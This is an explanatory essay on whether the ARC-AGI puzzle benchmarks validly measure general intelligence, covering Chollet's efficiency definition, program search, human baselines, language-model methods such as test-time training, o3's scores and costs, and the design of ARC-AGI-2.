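# Is ARC-AGI a valid yardstick of progress toward general intelligence?

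## Chollet's definition of intelligence and the first puzzles, 2019 to 2023

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published the first in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the series. It has three versions: ARC-AGI-1, the original grid puzzles; ARC-AGI-2, harder grid puzzles from 2025; and ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions from 2026. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reserves the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that could learn whatever people can learn, at least as efficiently, and presents the scores as a measure of how far machines still fall short of that. Critics doubt that puzzles on coloured grids can support such a broad conclusion.

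The disagreement is about validity, the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion people draw from it. A test of learning ability is valid if solving its items uses that ability, if nobody can pass another way, and if those who do well on it also learn well elsewhere. An eye chart, for example, is a poor test of sight if patients can memorise it beforehand.

### Intelligence as efficiency

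In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to how AI researchers had measured progress. They would pick a task that seems to require intelligence in people, such as chess, and build the program that performed best at it. But a program can become very good at a known task by means that have little to do with intelligence, because its programmers can write their own knowledge into it or give it practically unlimited practice. Chollet's example of practice was OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat champions, but within days of the public getting access to it, ordinary players found reliable ways to defeat it. Chollet wrote that experimenters can "buy" skill in these ways, which hides how well the system itself copes with anything new.

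He therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how well a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* page reduces this to a question, "how quickly can you learn new skills?" The 2019 paper has a formula, which in simplified form is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

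Skill is the system's performance on a task, weighted by how much the task matters. The other terms are defined using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a task's solution that training does not provide. It is zero if the shortest program that handles everything in training also handles the test, and close to one if that program does not help at all. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant information that training adds, so a thousand copies of one example count no more than one.

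Suppose two systems get full marks on the same task, which has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first had 0.1 of the solution built in and got 0.2 from training, so its intelligence score is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second had 0.6 built in and got 0.4 from training, so its score is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6. The systems are equally skilled, but the first counts as more than three times as intelligent because it needed less built-in knowledge and training.

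Chollet mentioned efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions to the fraction but left them out of the 2019 version. Omitting computation soon mattered, because a system could find its answers by trying an enormous number of possibilities without any penalty.

### The grid puzzles

ARC consists of 1,000 handmade puzzles, called tasks. Each task shows at least two example pairs, and typically three (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024, *ARC Prize 2024*). In each pair, an unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input grid, choosing the output grid's size and the colour of every cell. An attempt fails if even one cell is wrong. Chollet originally allowed three attempts per task, and the ARC Prize Foundation now allows two.

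Chollet published 800 of the tasks, 400 easier ones for training and 400 for evaluation, and kept 200 hidden. The Foundation later split the hidden tasks into a private set of 100, which it uses only for offline competitions, and a semi-private set of 100, which it uses to test commercial models over the internet.

The puzzles contain no words and require no facts about the world, but they presuppose what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the basic notions that humans are thought to have from early childhood. These include the notions that objects hold together and persist, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and that shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides. Chollet also lists agents with goals, because people can read an input and an output as the start and end of a purposeful process. He hoped to make the comparison between people and machines fair by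 confining the test to notions that every person already has.

*Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) used a very easy puzzle as its tutorial. Each input contains a red line and a cyan line. In each output, the red line extends horizontally, the cyan line extends vertically, and the cell where they cross is yellow. Suppose the test input is a black ten-by-ten grid with the red line in row four and the cyan line in column seven. The solver colours the rest of row four red and the rest of column seven cyan, makes the crossing yellow, and leaves the other 81 cells black. Because the lines' positions differ between examples, a rule like "colour row four red" would be wrong, and the solver has to see two objects and a relation between them.

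An ARC score is the percentage of tasks solved, not a calculation of Chollet's formula. Nobody measures the system's priors, its experience, or the generalisation difficulty of each task, and the algorithmic complexity on which the formula relies has no general method of calculation. ARC's design instead tries to hold these terms steady. It limits the priors a solver needs to core knowledge and the experience it needs to a handful of examples, and the hidden tasks are meant to guarantee novelty. But a system's builders can supply far more than the solver needs, so two systems that both score 50% may have had very different amounts of help.

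### The dispute over the definition

The best-known rival definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 condensed some 70 existing definitions into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version adds up the agent's expected reward in every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. The sum does not depend on how the agent acquired its ability.

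Chollet objected that achieving goals is a matter of skill, and developers who know the environments in advance can give a system skill in one after another. He also doubted that a measure over all possible environments would describe anything people recognise as intelligence, since human ability is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but worse than a very crude rule of thumb at finding the longest one. In his account, intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and the range that interests us is the human one.

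In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose dropping intelligence from evaluation. They argue that the concept has no stable definition in psychology or neuroscience, and that testers gain nothing by positing a hidden trait behind the scores. They would instead measure generality, which they define as expected performance across a broad distribution of tasks and how steadily success holds up as the tasks get harder. As evidence against ARC, they report that the models that lead on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 do not necessarily lead on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer, and that ARC scores also poorly predict results on question answering and coding.

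That is a fair challenge to using ARC scores to judge which model is more useful, since a person who needs working code has little reason to care whether the model learned efficiently. It is a weaker challenge to Chollet's definition of intelligence. Popularity with users is a poor measure of learning ability, and models can do well on many practical tasks by using knowledge they already have, which Chollet wanted to discount. His objection to Legg and Hutter also applies here, because somebody has to choose the distribution of tasks, and developers can train for whatever they expect it to contain.

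Other evidence, though weak, points the opposite way. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rescored a set of ten cognitive abilities so that strength in one could no longer make up for failure in another. GPT-5's score fell from 58% to 24%, closer to the 10% to 18% that versions of it scored on ARC-AGI-2. The two percentages are on different scales, however, so their closeness may be a coincidence.

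Even those who like Chollet's definition may find it too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on his paper, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) questions the step from definition to test, warning that a definition built so tightly around one class of abstraction puzzle may end up measuring aptitude at that class. An ARC puzzle takes minutes and has one exact answer, which makes it very different from learning to negotiate or speak Portuguese, which takes months and depends on other people.

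Chollet defends the grid format by pointing to the variety of tasks within it. Each task follows its own logic, so ARC tests the ability to pick up an unfamiliar rule, and the grids are only the medium. He predicted that people could program a human-level ARC solver to do a wide range of everyday human tasks just by showing it a handful of examples. Only evidence from outside the puzzles can settle that claim. The Foundation's later position is more modest. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between machines and people, which changes as machines improve and so calls for new versions. On that reading, a low score counts against a claim of general intelligence, but a high score does not establish one.

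The 2019 paper was in fact candid about most of this. Chollet listed five weaknesses in his own test:

- He had not quantified how much generalisation the tasks demand.
- He had not established validity, which he took in the psychometricians' sense of predicting performance outside the test, and which would need large studies of people and, in time, of machines.
- A thousand tasks might overlap in their concepts enough to leave room for shortcuts.
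- All-or-nothing marking was coarse, and the format gave solvers little chance to try out a hypothesis and see what happens.
- The puzzles might not capture core knowledge properly, in part because psychologists themselves may not fully understand it.

For the shortcuts he proposed a practical remedy: hold public competitions on the hidden tasks, where any cheap trick ought to surface quickly.

### Program search, 2020 to 2023

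In 2020 Kaggle, a website for data science contests, ran the first ARC competition, which lasted three months and drew 913 teams competing for $20,000 in prizes. The leading entries relied on program search. In this method, a programmer writes a library of small grid operations, such as rotating a grid, cutting out each object or keeping the largest one. The software combines these operations into chains, runs every chain on the example inputs, and keeps those that reproduce all the example outputs. It then applies those chains to the test input.

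The method is feasible because a computer can check short chains quickly. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 chains of two and 100 million chains of four. A machine that checks a million chains a second finishes all the chains of four in under two minutes. Each extra link multiplies the work by a hundred, so chains of five would take nearly three hours and chains of six more than eleven days. This growth, called combinatorial explosion, rules out blind search for any puzzle with a long solution. ARC-AGI-1 has few such puzzles. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report that most of its tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning.

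The winner, who competed as icecuber, wrote 142 operations by hand. The runners-up used 50 operations and a genetic algorithm, which builds new chains of operations from parts of promising ones. The winning program scored 21% on the 100 private tasks, the runners-up's program scored 19%, and the two together scored about 31%, according to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023). No deep-learning entry scored above 1%.

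Chollet's formula would give the winning program a low score, because most of its relevant knowledge came from its author and it learned nothing on one puzzle that helped with the next. The accuracy score did not penalize it for either. The winner wrote that they did not feel the solution "brings us closer to AGI".

The problem looked larger when the Foundation later reviewed all the 2020 submissions. It found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team, and that every team had used some form of brute-force search. Chollet and colleagues concluded that a large part of the dataset was too open to such methods to give a useful signal about progress toward AGI. They also wrote that a score of 49% had been technically achievable in 2020. This slightly overstates the finding, because a single system would have had to pick out the correct answer to each task from the different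 teams' entries. By the end of 2024, the best single brute-force entry had scored 40%. The pooled figure is still the one that matters for validity, because it shows that solvers could complete about half of the private tasks without the ability the test was supposed to require.

Progress after that was slow. Lab42, a non-profit laboratory in Davos, held two more contests in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes, and programmers wrote better libraries of operations. By the end of 2023 the top score was 33%, from a team called MindsAI that had begun to adjust a neural network's weights on the examples of each puzzle. The original GPT-3, with a direct prompt, had scored zero on the public evaluation tasks. Chollet and colleagues took the near-stagnation as a sign that progress toward AGI had stalled while language models grew. They may be right, but their conclusion relies heavily on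 this test, and by their own account half of it gave them little useful information.

### How well people do

ARC-AGI is promoted as a test that people find easy, so the human baseline matters almost as much as the machine score. The Foundation's original figure came from two testers. Johnson and colleagues later recruited online workers for a sample of the training tasks, and *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to all 800 public tasks, with about ten people on each.

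| Source | People | Tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet and colleagues | 2 testers | Private evaluation | 97% and 98%; 100% between them |
| Johnson and colleagues | 95 online workers | 40 from the training set | 83.8% on average |
| LeGris and colleagues | 783 online workers | 400 training | 76.2% on average |
| LeGris and colleagues | 946 online workers | 400 public evaluation | 64.2% on average |

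Much of the spread comes from the choice of puzzles. Johnson and colleagues chose their 40 tasks only from training tasks with output grids no larger than 15 by 15. The Kaggle winner's program scored 57.5% on those 40 tasks, nearly three times its score on the private ones. Comparing human scores on training tasks with machine scores on private tasks therefore exaggerates the gap between people and machines.

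The people tested also differed. Two testers who will sit through a whole set of puzzles are presumably able and willing, whereas online workers vary a great deal. On the evaluation tasks, a third of them solved everything they tried and 16.7% solved nothing. About a quarter of the workers on those tasks left before finishing, so the true average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on whether the missing answers count as failures or successes. The table's averages for online workers allow three attempts. The evaluation average is 47.8% with one attempt and 60.2% with two, which is the Foundation's present rule.

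LeGris and colleagues found that 790 of the 800 tasks, or almost 99%, were each solved by at least one person. This supports the claim that the puzzles are within human reach, but it is a pooled figure, like the 49% for the 2020 programs, and not any individual's score. Vahdati and colleagues list human performance on ARC-AGI-1 as 100% in their comparison of the benchmark's versions. A system that scores 80% is 20 percentage points below that figure but well above the average online worker.

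### One concept, ten puzzles

A correct answer doesn't show how the solver reached it. Moskvichev and colleagues pointed out that a program might solve a counting puzzle in the original corpus without being able to count, because something else about that particular grid led it to the answer. They built ConceptARC, which groups puzzles by concept. It covers 16 concepts that occur in Chollet's tasks, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten new tasks for each concept and three test inputs per task, 480 inputs in all. Each group presents the same concept in quite different ways, so solving most of a group is much stronger evidence that a solver has grasped the concept than solving a single puzzle. Moskvichev and colleagues also kept the tasks easy on purpose, because they thought the original corpus was so hard that its scores might not show real progress on simple concepts.

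They tested 415 online participants, the two top Kaggle programs and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model at the time, which received the grids as rows of numbers. Averaged over the 16 concepts, people solved 91% of the inputs, the Kaggle winner 51%, the runner-up 28% and GPT-4 19%. People scored above 80% on every concept, while the Kaggle winner ranged from 77% on extending a line to the boundary to 23% on copying an object. One would expect such uneven results if the program's success depended on which operations happened to be in its library. A person who made a mistake might copy an object into the right place and then wrongly delete the original, while the program's wrong answers often had no visible connection to the concept.

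The comparison somewhat favors people. Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 67 of their 482 recruits for failing very simple puzzles or giving nonsensical explanations, a stricter filter than the one in H-ARC, and people saw the puzzles as pictures, while the machines received text. A few tasks were ambiguous, and a few others could be solved by copying the input unchanged, though copying would not solve every task in a group. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that by 2025 reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, had approached and in some cases passed human accuracy on the text version of these puzzles.

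## Language models and the puzzles in 2024, from GPT-4o to o3

### The debate of June 2024

In June 2024 Chollet and Knoop went on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast to announce the ARC Prize, a contest with just over $1 million in prizes. In much of the episode, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), Chollet and Patel argue about large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT.

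Chollet held that a language model stores millions of small patterns from its training text and answers a question by retrieving one that fits and applying it. In his view, a bigger model holds more patterns and so has more skill, but it still can't put together a new one for a problem unlike any in its training text. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said that models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common on the internet, but failed at nine, although the rule is no harder. He argued that ARC puzzles expose the same weakness because each follows a very simple rule that nobody has posted online.

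Patel answered with the example of Gemini 1.5, a Google model that could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after receiving a grammar book and a dictionary. Chollet assumed that the model had reused a template from its training data. Patel also objected to the word "memorization". He argued that a child who drills algebra for a year and can then solve any algebra problem has learned algebra, and he saw no reason to describe a model differently. He thought that people and models lie on one spectrum of generalisation, and that models generalise better as they grow. Still, he was intrigued that models failed at such simple puzzles, and he found the explanations he had heard from optimists contrived.

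Chollet's reply about Gemini could explain away almost any success, because nobody can search a model's training data for every possible template. ARC was supposed to settle such arguments by guaranteeing that the tasks were new. But Chollet acknowledged that a developer might beat ARC too by training a model on millions of similar generated puzzles, so a high score alone would not persuade him. He wanted to see many cases of a model adapting on the fly to something truly novel. He said that if a language model reached 80% on ARC within a year, without training designed to anticipate the test, the field was "quite possibly" on track for AGI, but he doubted that a model would do so.

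Patel named no result that would change his own mind, though he described two ways somebody might win. A new algorithm built around program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, would put AI on a new track. A makeshift but valid method using existing models would suggest that intelligence is largely a matter of directing a model to the right part of what it has already learned. He said his most optimistic friends expected developers to add deliberate step-by-step thinking to language models within a couple of years, by rewarding chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. They thought this would be fairly easy, but Chollet thought it was the hard part.

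The contest offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the private set. Knoop called 85% the lower bound of average human performance, though the online workers in H-ARC averaged 60.2% on the public evaluation tasks. Chollet and colleagues justified the prize by claiming that progress toward AGI had stalled. They required winners to publish their code because the leading companies no longer shared their methods. Entries ran offline for up to 12 hours on a single graphics processor. These rules excluded commercial models, so the organisers added a public leaderboard on which an entry could spend up to $10,000, about a thousand times the computing budget of a contest entry.

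### Thousands of programs for each puzzle

Within days of the podcast, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a method that used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, described four steps:

1. Show GPT-4o the puzzle as images and as text, including lists of which same-coloured cells touch and which cells change between input and output. Add handwritten examples of careful reasoning about other puzzles.
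2. Have it reason about the rule and write a Python program that carries it out. Repeat this about 5,000 times.
3. Run every program on the example inputs. Pick the 12 most promising failures, show GPT-4o what each one produced beside the correct output, and ask for corrections, about 3,000 in all.
4. Apply the programs that reproduce every example to the test input, and submit the three most common answers.

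This method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation tasks and 72% of a sample of the easier training tasks. With two attempts, the figures were 48% and 70%. Without the revision step, the score was 37%. With sampling alone, each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points, and Greenblatt calculated that reaching 70% would take about two million programs per puzzle.

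Greenblatt first presented the 50% as a clear improvement on the previous record of 34%, which was set on the private set. Commenters pointed out that the system holding that record had scored 52% or more on the public set, and Greenblatt agreed and corrected his post. The Foundation then tested a version with 2,048 programs per task. It scored 42% on all 400 public evaluation tasks and 43% on the semi-private set.

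ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* (2024) listed these figures alongside those of the program that won the 2020 Kaggle competition. That program scored 39% on the public tasks, almost as much as Greenblatt's method, but only 17% on the semi-private ones. The two therefore looked nearly equal on the public set, although Greenblatt's method did far better on unseen puzzles. GPT-4o without the search scored 9% on the public tasks and 5% on the semi-private ones.

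### Model or search?

The jump from 5% to 43% started a dispute about its cause. In the comments on the Redwood Research blog, one reader said that using 5,000 programs per puzzle seemed more like luck than reasoning, and that success with fewer than 500 would be more convincing. Greenblatt replied that an updated version reached 36% with about 256, but this changed the reader's opinion only slightly. Others credited Greenblatt, who had designed the prompts, sorted the puzzles into two types and rewritten the grids so that GPT-4o could interpret them. He accepted some of the credit, but compared his work to teaching, or to giving a blind person tools for seeing.

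Greenblatt argued that, given his result, three beliefs could not all be true: that scoring 50% on ARC requires at least a little learning on each puzzle, that choosing among several thousand programs is not learning, and that language models never learn while answering. He rejected the third belief because several thousand random Python programs would almost never include a correct one. GPT-4o must therefore have learned something from the examples before it wrote its programs.

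Chollet instead described this as program synthesis, the approach he had recommended all along, with a language model limiting the combinatorial explosion by guessing where to search. Greenblatt objected that if any system with a Python interpreter counts as a hybrid of neural network and symbolic search, the claim that AI needs such hybrids has little content.

Their positions are closer than they sound. Both accept that GPT-4o narrowed an enormous space of programs to a few thousand plausible ones, and that it could rarely pick out the right one without outside checking. But Chollet's strongest statements on the podcast, that models only fetch stored solutions, are hard to reconcile with that narrowing, because a stored solution would not normally fit a puzzle written to have no precedent.

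### Training on the puzzle itself

The contest's best entries instead used test-time training, the method MindsAI had pioneered in 2023, which adjusts a model's weights on each puzzle's examples. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) gives a full account of one version.

From a puzzle with three examples, the software makes three practice puzzles, each hiding the output of one example and keeping the other two as worked examples. It then flips and rotates the grids and swaps their colours, which leaves the underlying rule intact, to make up to 250 practice puzzles in total. The model trains briefly on these, changing only a small set of added weights that starts fresh for each new puzzle. It then predicts the real test output for several flipped or rotated versions of the puzzle, and a vote decides between the predictions.

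The method raised the score of an eight-billion-parameter model, small by the standards of 2024, from 18.3% to 47.1% on the public evaluation tasks. The model had already trained on synthetic ARC-like puzzles. Combined with another team's models, one of which wrote programs, the method reached 62.8%, slightly above the average online worker, but the combined system scored only 47.5% on the semi-private set. Akyürek and colleagues suggested that the semi-private tasks differ more from the training data, and acknowledged that their base model might have seen the public tasks.

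A team called the ARChitects won the 2024 contest with 53.5% on the private set, also using test-time training. MindsAI scored 55.5% but did not release its code, so it could not claim a prize. Nobody won the $600,000 grand prize. According to Chollet and colleagues, no system that predicted grids directly with frozen weights had scored above 11%.

### Writing the rule or predicting the grid

Greenblatt's system wrote a rule as a program and then ran it, which is called induction. Test-time training in the form described above uses transduction, in which the model outputs the answer grid directly without stating a rule. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two by training copies of the same eight-billion-parameter model on the same puzzles, one to write programs and the other to predict grids.

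The two copies had similar scores, yet each failed most of the puzzles the other solved. Retraining with different random starting points gave much the same division, so chance doesn't explain it. Induction did better at counting, exact calculation and rules that combine several steps, while transduction did better at judgements that are easy to see but hard to code, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Li and colleagues combined them by trying programs first, because a program can be checked against the examples, and predicting the grid only if no program fitted. In their largest system, induction scored 38% on the public evaluation tasks, transduction with test-time training scored 43%, and the combination scored 56.75%. A version that used less compute to meet the contest's limits scored 19% on the private set.

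The two models may have solved different puzzles partly because the grid-predicting (transduction) model was weak. In the original comparison, it solved 42.2% of the puzzles that the program-writing model solved. That share rose to 73.5% with the better test-time training of Akyürek and colleagues.

Li and colleagues also sorted the puzzles into five groups by how often people solved them. Their models did better than people on the hardest fifth and worse on the easiest. So although the models' overall score was close to the human average, they did not find the same puzzles easy as people did. This weakens any inference from "human-level on ARC" to human-like learning.

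Both studies relied on the kind of preparation that Chollet had warned about. Li and colleagues trained on as many as 400,000 synthetic puzzles and asked in their paper whether this was cheating. They thought it wasn't, because people had written only 160 example programs and language models had recombined those to produce the rest, so the system needed little human data, though a lot of computation. This argument is reasonable as a count of human labour but less convincing under Chollet's definition, since the language models added knowledge of their own when they recombined the programs. Li and colleagues also acknowledged the more basic limit that their system did not get better at learning by solving new puzzles.

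These results support half of Chollet's thesis. A frozen model answering directly did badly, and every system that did well in the 2024 contest added search or training on the puzzle at hand. On the podcast, he had praised test-time training for supplying the adaptation that language models lacked. The results give less support to the other half, that language models are a side road on the way to general intelligence, because almost every leading system was built around one. But the best of these systems had practised on large numbers of similar puzzles, so they did not meet his condition for changing his mind.

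### o3 in December 2024

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that the Foundation had already tested at two settings. o3 made six separate attempts, or samples, at each task at the lower setting and 1,024 at the higher one, which used about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported scores on the semi-private set of 75.7% at the lower setting and 87.5% at the higher. Two days earlier, ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) had listed the record on that set as 53.6%, held by the programmer Jeremy Berman.

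| System | Public evaluation | Semi-private |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct prompt | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview, direct prompt | 21% | 18% |
| 2020 Kaggle winner | 39% | 17% |
| Greenblatt | 42% | 43% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 62.8% | 47.5% |
| Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% |
| o3, 6 samples | 82.8% | 75.7% |
| o3, 1,024 samples | 91.5% | 87.5% |

The Foundation now estimates the cost at about $27 per semi-private task for the lower setting and $4,560 for the higher. It had paid people roughly $5 per task. The higher score passed the contest's 85% target but was not eligible for the prize, which required open code, a tiny budget and testing on the private set.

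OpenAI told the Foundation that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles, and gave no further details. The Foundation had no version without this training to test, so nobody outside the company could tell how much it had helped. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that this was a different model from the one tested in December. The released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private set at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The 87.5% from December was therefore the result of a particular system run at a particular expense, and the public never got to use that system. We can't conclude from the lower scores that the December result came from training on the puzzles, since the released model also used less computation.

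### What o3's score meant

Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. He wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, which earlier models could not, and that no amount of extra computation would have brought GPT-4 to o3's level. He did not consider o3 AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Even at the higher compute setting, it missed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks. He acknowledged that he was speculating when he suggested that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, with a second model judging which were promising. He described this as program search in natural language.

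If Chollet was right about how o3 worked, it confirmed his view that models needed search. But OpenAI researchers attributed the gains to more reinforcement learning, which rewards successful reasoning. Patel's friends had predicted very nearly this six months earlier. If "program search" includes a model writing out its thoughts in English, Chollet's theory becomes hard to refute, because almost any model that reasons before answering would fit it.

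Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, complained that o3 had trained on public ARC puzzles, that OpenAI's presentation had not made this clear enough to viewers comparing it with earlier systems, and that success on one narrow kind of puzzle is weak evidence of general intelligence. OpenAI researchers replied that the puzzles were a tiny part of o3's training data and that they had not tuned the final model specially for ARC. The training set is meant to teach solvers the format and the core knowledge, so using it broke no rule, and 300 puzzles is very few compared with the 400,000 that Li and colleagues used. Marcus's complaint about the comparison is stronger, because a chart comparing a model that had this training with models that lacked it does not separate the effect of the training from other improvements. On narrowness, the Foundation itself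 has said that passing ARC-AGI does not amount to AGI.

Melanie Mitchell, one of the creators of ConceptARC, asked whether o3 had solved the puzzles through the kind of abstraction they were meant to test or through a compute-heavy search that a person would never need. Nobody can tell from the final grids, and OpenAI did not publish the model's reasoning.

Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud, who had worked on the earlier ARC contests at Lab42, argued in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that ARC puzzles are a special type of problem that can be solved by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations. They argued that o3 solved them this way. Most real-world problems supply neither a list of operations nor a chance to test answers in advance, so Pfister and Jud concluded that the method could not lead to AGI.

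Their account of the puzzles fits the success of program search in 2020. Applied to o3, it is a guess, and the small number of samples o3 needed is some evidence against it. Chollet and colleagues had estimated that a method like Greenblatt's would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, whereas o3 passed 75% with six samples per task. But each sample was long. The cheaper run used 33.5 million tokens (word fragments or symbols) across 600 samples, or about 56,000 per sample, which leaves plenty of room for trial and error within each one. Even so, o3's guesses must have been far better than GPT-4o's, and making good guesses about an unfamiliar rule is a large part of what Chollet set out to measure.

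### Whether cost should count

After o3, the Foundation required every reported result to include its cost. It argued that intelligence is efficiency, and that accuracy alone can't separate an intelligent system from a crude one because blind search could solve ARC with unlimited computing power. Chollet and colleagues had already concluded that a score no longer describes a method alone, but a method run on a given budget. Results from o1, the reasoning model before o3, supported this view, since accuracy rose by roughly equal steps each time computation increased by the same factor.

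The usual objection is that prices fall quickly. Greenblatt had argued in June 2024 that strict limits hide useful warnings, because a system that does a job at ten times the cost of human labour will probably do it for much less within a few years. Chollet expected o3's price to fall in the same way and advised readers to plan for it. In December 2025 the Foundation verified a score of 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per task, nearly 400 times cheaper than o3's 87.5% a year earlier. Some of that drop may not come from greater efficiency, since developers had also had another year to prepare their models for puzzles of this kind.

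Dollars are an unreliable measure of computation. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives a cost of $6,677 for o3's cheaper run on the 400 public tasks. The Foundation's page now gives $66,772 for the same run, but at its stated price of $80 per million tokens, the 111 million tokens would cost $8,880. OpenAI had not set a price for o3 at the time, so every figure is based on another product's price. Token counts are more stable, though a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

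Cost per task is still useful for comparing systems tested at about the same time, and for spotting scores achieved through brute-force computation. It is a poor stand-in for Chollet's definition, which penalises practice, not computation. A developer can spend heavily on training a model on ARC-like puzzles and then use it to answer each new one for a few cents. That system would look highly efficient by cost per task, despite the enormous amount of practice it had needed.

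## ARC-AGI-2 since 2025: harder puzzles and what a correct answer shows

The Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after o3's result, but work on it began in late 2021, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) in *ARC-AGI-2*. By then, the first Kaggle contest had shown how many of the original puzzles program search could solve. The new version has different puzzles but keeps the coloured grids, the handful of examples and the two attempts.

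### Several rules at once

The designers first dropped from the evaluation sets every puzzle that any program had solved in the 2020 contest. They then wrote new ones around four kinds of difficulty:

- Several rules interact. In one puzzle, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and fits each one into the hole that has its shape.
- Each step depends on the one before. The solver places objects one at a time, and nobody can tell where the fourth belongs without having placed the third.
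- Context decides how a rule applies. The solver stacks shapes at the side of the grid, and the colour of an outline determines whether that means the left or the right.
- The puzzle defines its own symbols. Coloured rectangles with holes in them serve as a key, so that a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes.

All of this makes program search harder, because each extra step multiplies the number of chains to try. The 2020 Kaggle winner scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1 but 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Newer methods did hardly better on ARC-AGI-2. As of May 2025, the released version of o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and the ARChitects' winning system from 2024 scored 56% and 2.5%. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise.

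Average human scores barely moved, from 64.2% on the old puzzles to 60% on the new ones (ARC Prize, 2025). A system that had learned to work out unfamiliar rules should not lose nearly all of its score when a puzzle combines three rules instead of one, so the collapse in AI scores is a reason to distrust the high scores on ARC-AGI-1. However, some of the collapse was by design. The Foundation had studied where reasoning models failed and wrote puzzles to match, and any test built that way will start with low scores.

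Chollet and colleagues also fixed a leak of information about the private puzzles. Every contest from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles, and entrants received about 10,000 scores on them, each a small hint about which changes improved a program. Contestants now see only their scores on the semi-private set until the contest closes. The public, semi-private and private sets have 120 puzzles each, and average human accuracy on them differs by no more than one percentage point, so a system that does much better on the public set has probably been tuned to it.

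### Where the "100%" for people comes from

For the human baseline, the Foundation tested 407 members of the public in a conference room in San Diego. Each received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. The Foundation kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. About a third of the puzzles had several test inputs, and for these, solving one input was enough.

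The human panel's "100%" on the leaderboard follows automatically from this entry rule, because the Foundation removed the puzzles that failed it. A pooled score can also be much higher than any individual's. If nine people try each puzzle and each has an independent 55% chance of solving it, 99% of the puzzles will be solved by at least two people, even though each person solves only about 55%. Vahdati and colleagues describe "expert panels" that solve every task, but the participants were not experts and never took the test together as a panel.

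The success rate for individuals depends on what one counts. The launch post gives 60%. The later paper gives 62% of attempts on all the candidate puzzles and 66% on those selected. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a blog post, argues for 53% at most, because about 4.8 people on average solved each semi-private puzzle and the Foundation had said that 9 or 10 tried each one.

That last divisor is probably too big. The paper records 13,405 attempts on 1,848 test inputs, or 7.3 per input. Dividing the same attempts by the 1,417 puzzles mentioned in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives 9.5, so the "9 or 10" seems to count a person twice on a puzzle with two test inputs. Dividing 4.8 solvers by 7.3 gives 66%, the same as in the paper.

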